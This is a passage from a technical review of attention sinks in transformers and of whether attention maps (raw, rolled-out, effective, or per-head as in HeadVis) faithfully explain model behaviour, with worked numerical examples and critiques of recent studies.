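They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a large vision transformer. No-op sinks, in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Broadcast sinks, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector, in varying amounts, to every position.

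In interventions, setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final representation of the image, but doing the same to a broadcast sink changed it substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so most of what these sinks added did not depend on the image. A broadcast sink would correctly score as important on weight times length, but its contribution would hardly help explain why the model treated two images differently.

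The idea that a head needs somewhere to put its attention accounts for no-op sinks but not broadcast sinks. The argument about mixing is compatible with both, because adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change the differences between those states. The GPT-2 account explains why the first position gets a high score, but not what its value vector contributes.

Fesser and colleagues studied images, but in text generators the causal mask allows a start marker to attend only to itself, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*. Its vectors are therefore the same for every text, so it cannot normally carry information about a particular one. But Zhu and colleagues cite other recent work suggesting that sinks can carry global information and shape a model's output. Later sinks could do this because they can attend to earlier tokens. *Massive Activations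 in Large Language Models* gives an example sentence in which LLaMA2-70B's attention also gathers on the second token.

Zhu and colleagues also made the start marker carry such information by letting it attend to the whole prompt in one layer, with nothing else changed. Average accuracy on four tests with images rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four models, compared with the same step-by-step prompting without the change. Attention also shifted from the marker to the words and images in the prompt. So information placed in a sink can reach the output, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary start marker contributes anything specific to a text.

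### Leaving sinks off the heat map

Because sinks make the other tokens on a heat map look almost white, researchers often drop them and divide the remaining weights by their sum. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the start marker, 0.07 to "dull", 0.02 to "film" and 0.01 to "was". After rescaling, the three words have 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The map is now readable and still shows which word gets the most weight, because rescaling preserves the ranking. But it looks the same as the map of a head that gave nothing to the sink and ten times as much weight to each word.

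The loss matters more when someone averages several heads. Here are two invented heads and two ways to combine them:

| | Start marker | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Average first, then drop the marker and rescale | | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Drop the marker and rescale each head, then average | | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Head B is nearly idle, but rescaling it first gives it as much influence as head A and puts "film" ahead of "dull".

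Rescaling also describes a calculation that the model never performed. When Fesser and colleagues removed the attention to no-op sinks, the image representations changed considerably, although setting the sinks' values to zero had little effect. The weight on such a sink matters because it keeps attention away from other tokens. Dropping a broadcast sink also hides a real contribution. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) makes a related objection that conclusions drawn only from attention between words are not warranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

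A better attention map would show the sink separately and shade each token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector. Readers could then see when a head is idle, though the map would still describe only one head's output.

### Whether a different design removes sinks

Some changes to a model only move the attention sink to a different token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* compared two models of 160 million parameters, one of which was trained with an extra token at the start of every text. In that model, attention gathered on the extra token across layers and heads, and the model needed to keep only that token to process long texts well, while the other model needed several initial tokens. Researchers add similar tokens, called *registers*, to vision transformers. Fesser and colleagues found that registers absorbed most of the attention that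 had gone to other sinks, but that the registers themselves included both no-op and broadcast sinks.

Softmax-1 stops the first token from dominating attention, and it did not make the models worse at predicting text. A head can still perform a no-op, because the 1 in the denominator acts like an invisible token whose score and value are both zero. This may be why the result doesn't contradict Barbero and colleagues' claim that models need a way to limit mixing. Kaul and colleagues trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, so they did not test the long texts for which sinks are supposed to matter most.

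*Gating* gives each attention head a learned control that can reduce its output. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with gates, no-op sinks disappeared, as expected, but broadcast sinks became far more common. They then added a separate path that sends shared information to all positions without attention, and a penalty for using attention to do this.

| Design | Broadcast sinks per image | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
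|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 60.2 |
| Gates | 3.80 | 61.0 |
| Separate path | 0.04 | 54.9 |
| Gates and separate path | 0.53 | 60.6 |

The design with the fewest broadcast sinks was the least accurate, so fewer sinks alone don't mean a model is better.

Sinks also persist in models that attend to only a small part of the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 109 billion parameters in which each query uses only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, even if the text has a million tokens. One is always the block around the current token, and a small scoring network selects the rest. Nearly every query selects the same early block, so Lai and colleagues had to divide the work on that block among several parts of the processor. The scoring network learns to imitate the main attention weights, so this suggests that the model's heads still rely on a sink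 near the start of the text.

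## Tests of attention maps in current language models

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so it computes 1,024 attention distributions for every token it generates. A heat map shows only one number per word, so making one requires combining the heads or choosing among them. In recent tests, this decision largely determined whether the map was useful.

### Combining heads and layers

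A simple method is to average the heads in the last layer and ignore the others. But the last layer's weights apply to hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and allowing for the residual connection:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

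$W$ contains the averaged weights, with one row for each attending position, and $I$ gives each position a weight of 1 on itself.

*Attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices across layers. For example, a two-layer transformer might read "dull film" and base its prediction on the final state at "film". Each table cell gives two invented weights, first on "dull" and then on "film".

| Attending position | Layer 1 | Layer 1, corrected | Layer 2 | Layer 2, corrected |
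|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| "film" | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

Information from "dull" can reach the final state at "film" by two routes. It can stay at "dull" in layer 1 and move to "film" in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or move to "film" in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Rollout adds these products and assigns "dull" 0.36, although the layer 2 attention weight on "dull" is only 0.2.

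*Attention flow* treats the same weights as pipe capacities, so the narrowest pipe limits each route. The flow from "dull" is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and the flow from "film" is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. In deeper networks, routes share pipes, so an algorithm has to find the largest total flow instead of adding up the routes.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared the maps with gradients and with the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown word" token. They also tested DistilBERT on SST. The table gives the rank correlations for the last layer.

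| Map | Verb task, replacement | Verb task, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Tracing attention back through the layers helped a lot in the small model but hardly at all in DistilBERT. Both methods use only the attention weights, so they leave out the lengths of the value vectors and the effects of the feed-forward networks. The equal split between old state and attention is also assumed rather than measured.

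Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in models with a causal mask. Attention sinks make this worse. Suppose half of every position's attention goes to the first token in each of 32 layers. After the correction, a quarter of the remaining weight moves to the first token at every layer, and it stays there because that token can attend only to itself. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together have $0.75^{32}$ of the weight, or about 0.01 percent.

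### Weights that cannot affect the output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* shows that different attention weights in a single BERT head can produce exactly the same output. The head computes a weighted sum of vectors that lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors are combinations of others, so certain changes to the weights cancel out. In a 128-token text, there are at least 63 independent ways to change one position's weights without changing their sum or the head's output. These alternatives are more exact than those Jain and Wallace searched for, because nothing after the head changes.

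*Effective attention* is what remains of the attention weights after subtracting the part that cancels out in the head's output. In an invented head whose vectors are single numbers, every row of weights produces the same output, 1.8.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attention weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other weights with the same output | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
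| Effective attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Efficient attention | 0.66 | 0.41 | −0.07 |

In BERT's raw attention maps, attention to separators peaked in the middle layers and attention to punctuation peaked sharply in the last layers. Both peaks disappeared from the effective attention maps, which fits the fact that a token whose vector is zero always gets zero effective attention. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the raw and effective maps were identical, so the method changes nothing for a typical SST sentence.

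Effective attention is awkward to show as a heat map because its weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, therefore proposed *efficient attention*, which also preserves the sum of the weights. They claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but the last row of the table is a counterexample.

Both methods assign the same map to all weights that produce the same output. This removes the ambiguity, but the map may then show little about where the model attended. In the example, effective attention is proportional to the values 2, 1 and −1 wherever the attention falls. With 64 dimensions the effect is less extreme, but it should grow with the length of the text.

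### Whether a position still stands for its word

These attention maps label positions with words, even in deep layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that these labels stop being valid. They report that by the middle layers, hidden states were much less similar to the original word vectors. They also shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

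The first result does not show that the word is lost, because a layer can lower the similarity by re-encoding the word in new directions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* allowed for this by training a linear map from BERT's hidden states back to the input vectors. The map usually recovered the right token, though less reliably in later layers. The token at a position also typically remained the largest single contributor to the hidden state there, but the largest contributor can still supply a small share of the total.

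The second result is a good reason to distrust a map that merely looks sensible. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for it and don't explain how they judged structure. Some patterns should also survive shuffling for legitimate reasons; for example, a head that always attends to the previous token will do so whatever the words are.

### Finding where an answer came from

Question answering allows a check that film reviews don't, because the answer is often at a known place in the text. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used passages that contradict what a model has learned. One example places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation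 should highlight it.

The tests used five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, on four datasets. One attention method uses the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer. The other, *MechLight*, uses whichever head in any layer most favours the given answer over its rival. Both display the chosen head's attention weights. The score is the mean reciprocal rank of the answer token, which is 1 if the token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

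| Method | One contradicting passage | Two contradicting passages |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer head | 0.147 | 0.162 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 |

The first column gives medians across models and datasets, except for the last-layer head's 0.147, which is a mean. Replacing tokens one at a time had a median of 0.175 with one passage, and its results varied widely. The best and worst methods in the table both display a single head's weights, so attention can locate an answer fairly well if the head is well chosen.

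MechLight has an advantage, though, because it uses the rival answer, which it needs and a user often won't know. The test also treats the answer token as the right thing to highlight, but a model also needs the club's name to recognize that the passage is relevant. None of the methods was reliable in long passages. When two long passages competed, the attention methods tended to favour the earlier one and the other two methods tended to favour the later one, regardless of which the model had used.

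Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score each input token by the attention it receives across layers. They take the largest weight that any head gives the token in each layer, multiply it by 0.8, add 0.2, and then multiply the results across layers. A token with weights of 0.5 in two layers scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.92 × 0.28 = 0.26. The method therefore favors tokens that receive steady attention across layers. The added 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to zero when one layer gives it no attention.

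They tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 350 questions whose answers appear in a short passage. The first score measures how well a method ranks the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. For the second, they hid up to 20 percent of the passage's tokens from the model's attention, once starting with the highest-ranked tokens and once with the lowest-ranked, and compared how much each damaged the model's answer.

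| Method | Finding the answer | Hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to each token in turn) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP (traces the output back through the network) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout did little better than chance at finding the answer. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the many weak routes that rollout adds up. The drift towards early tokens is another likely cause, since it would also affect the ranking within the passage. Averaging the heads is probably not the main reason, because the consistency method still scored 0.570 when Lan and colleagues replaced the largest weight with the average.

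The first score favors methods that produce a map for every generated word, because it counts only their best map, and picking that one requires knowing the answer. AtMan produces only one map, so it couldn't benefit. The second score avoids this problem by averaging over all the generated words. On that score, attention consistency matches AttnLRP, and it slows the model down by 23 percent, compared with 53 percent for AttnLRP. But hiding an answer makes it hard for the model to copy, so any method that locates the answer should do well on this test, even if it misses everything else the model used.

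#### Heads selected with labelled examples

*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) selects attention heads using questions with known evidence. For 90 such questions, the researchers ran the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B on a long document, then replaced the evidence with material from another document and ran it again. They kept the heads whose attention to those positions fell the most. Few of the model's 1,536 heads stood out, and about 80 percent scored below a tenth of the maximum.

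They then averaged the selected heads' attention to find the evidence for 608 other questions. The F1 scores below compare this method with prompting the same model to cite its evidence.

| Evidence | Prompting | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.485 | 0.596 |
| Image | 0.617 | 0.776 |
| Text and image | 0.493 | 0.582 |

The selected heads did better in all three settings and took about 2 seconds per question instead of 16. The abstract's claim that the method matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doesn't hold for text. When both used a search tool that first retrieved likely passages, GPT-5.4 scored up to 0.888 and the selected heads scored 0.665.

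These results show that attention can locate supporting evidence, not that it explains an answer. The benchmark supplied the answers along with the questions, so the scores can't show what Qwen would have relied on to produce them. The selection step doesn't show this either. *MultAttnAttrib* calls it causal mediation analysis, but it measures how replacing the evidence changes a head's attention, not how the head changes the answer. The benchmark also draws on only 20 documents.

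All three tests favour attention because copying an answer, like translating, requires the model to retrieve information from a particular place in the input. Judging sentiment may not require this.

### Raising attention to function words

If attention weights show what a model depends on, increasing them should change what it does. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back gets 92 percent less attention on average than one 5 positions back. Dangal and Shakya suspected that function words relay context across such distances, so they added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head.

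At the strongest setting, attention to function words rose 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B. The effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | None significant, at best +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | As low as −5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | From +2.82 to −1.53, near zero overall |

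OPT improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse from 40 to 90. The evidence of harm to LLaMA-3B comes from two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call it preliminary. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't cause it, and that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain.

The experiment supports this less firmly than the table suggests. All the models are small, and the researchers verified the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, although much of the argument concerns longer distances. The shift is also puzzlingly small, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. In a single head with its other scores unchanged, a rise of only 16 to 24 percent would mean that function words already had about 80 percent of the attention.

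The paper also doesn't make clear what improved or got worse. It describes the effects in terms of "degradation", and the only percentage it defines under that name is the loss of attention with distance. If that is the outcome here, the experiment didn't test whether the models' predictions changed.

Another experiment did measure predictions. GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007 when Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between adjacent content words, and by 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They reason that a new comma adds a hidden state for the model to use, while extra attention to an old comma only amplifies what is already there. But the random words went into random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

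The last experiment tested whether models whose attention fades faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four invented names, and the model had to rank the right one first.

| Model | Loss of attention at 80 tokens (%) | Right name first at 80 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7 | 58.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7 | 84.0 |

The difference between LLaMA and OPT is what fading attention would predict, since the model that lost more attention retrieved fewer facts, although Dangal and Shakya write that it is the opposite. Three models can't establish a cause, and GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other two. The results within each of the larger models are better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view. OPT's score rose from 36 percent at 10 tokens to 84 percent at 80 tokens while its attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

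### Attention patterns as hypotheses

Averaging attention over all heads can hide what individual heads do, so many researchers now study heads one at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift from visualizing attention to intervening on heads to establish causes.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that uses attention patterns as a starting point for investigating what a head does. The tool shows where a head attends across many texts, so researchers can form a hypothesis about its function and write new texts to test it. They can also break down the attention score and the head's output into *features*, directions in the hidden states that correspond to recognizable properties.

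One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention score came from features for the "ee" sound at both positions, and the head's output favoured a line break as the next token. The head was apparently using the rhyme to predict where the line would end. The attention map alone shows a high weight on the line break, but not the reason for it or its effect on the prediction.

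Another head was harder to interpret. It attended between names of places and people, and from "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head picks out the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

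The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features into the hidden state at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The peak on "a" therefore had a cause, but it was not evidence about the word "a" itself.

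These interventions show what makes the head attend, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. What makes a head attend can itself be surprising. For example, one head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, but it does so strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor its features had revealed this limit.

Luger and colleagues think a single head is probably the wrong unit to study, but nobody yet knows what the right units look like. The head that links the parts of years also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. One job may also be spread over several heads, though they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Some units may match so many kinds of content that no short description covers them. Earlier work had found another head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. This head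 seems to pick out whatever the text has marked as relevant, but Luger and colleagues couldn't state its job precisely enough to test it.

The tool makes it easier to look for more cases, and the website Neuronpedia now offers it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). But Luger and colleagues have so far examined only one pair of tokens at a time, and softmax makes tokens compete for attention. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. A peak on the second kind would then depend on the first kind being absent from the text.
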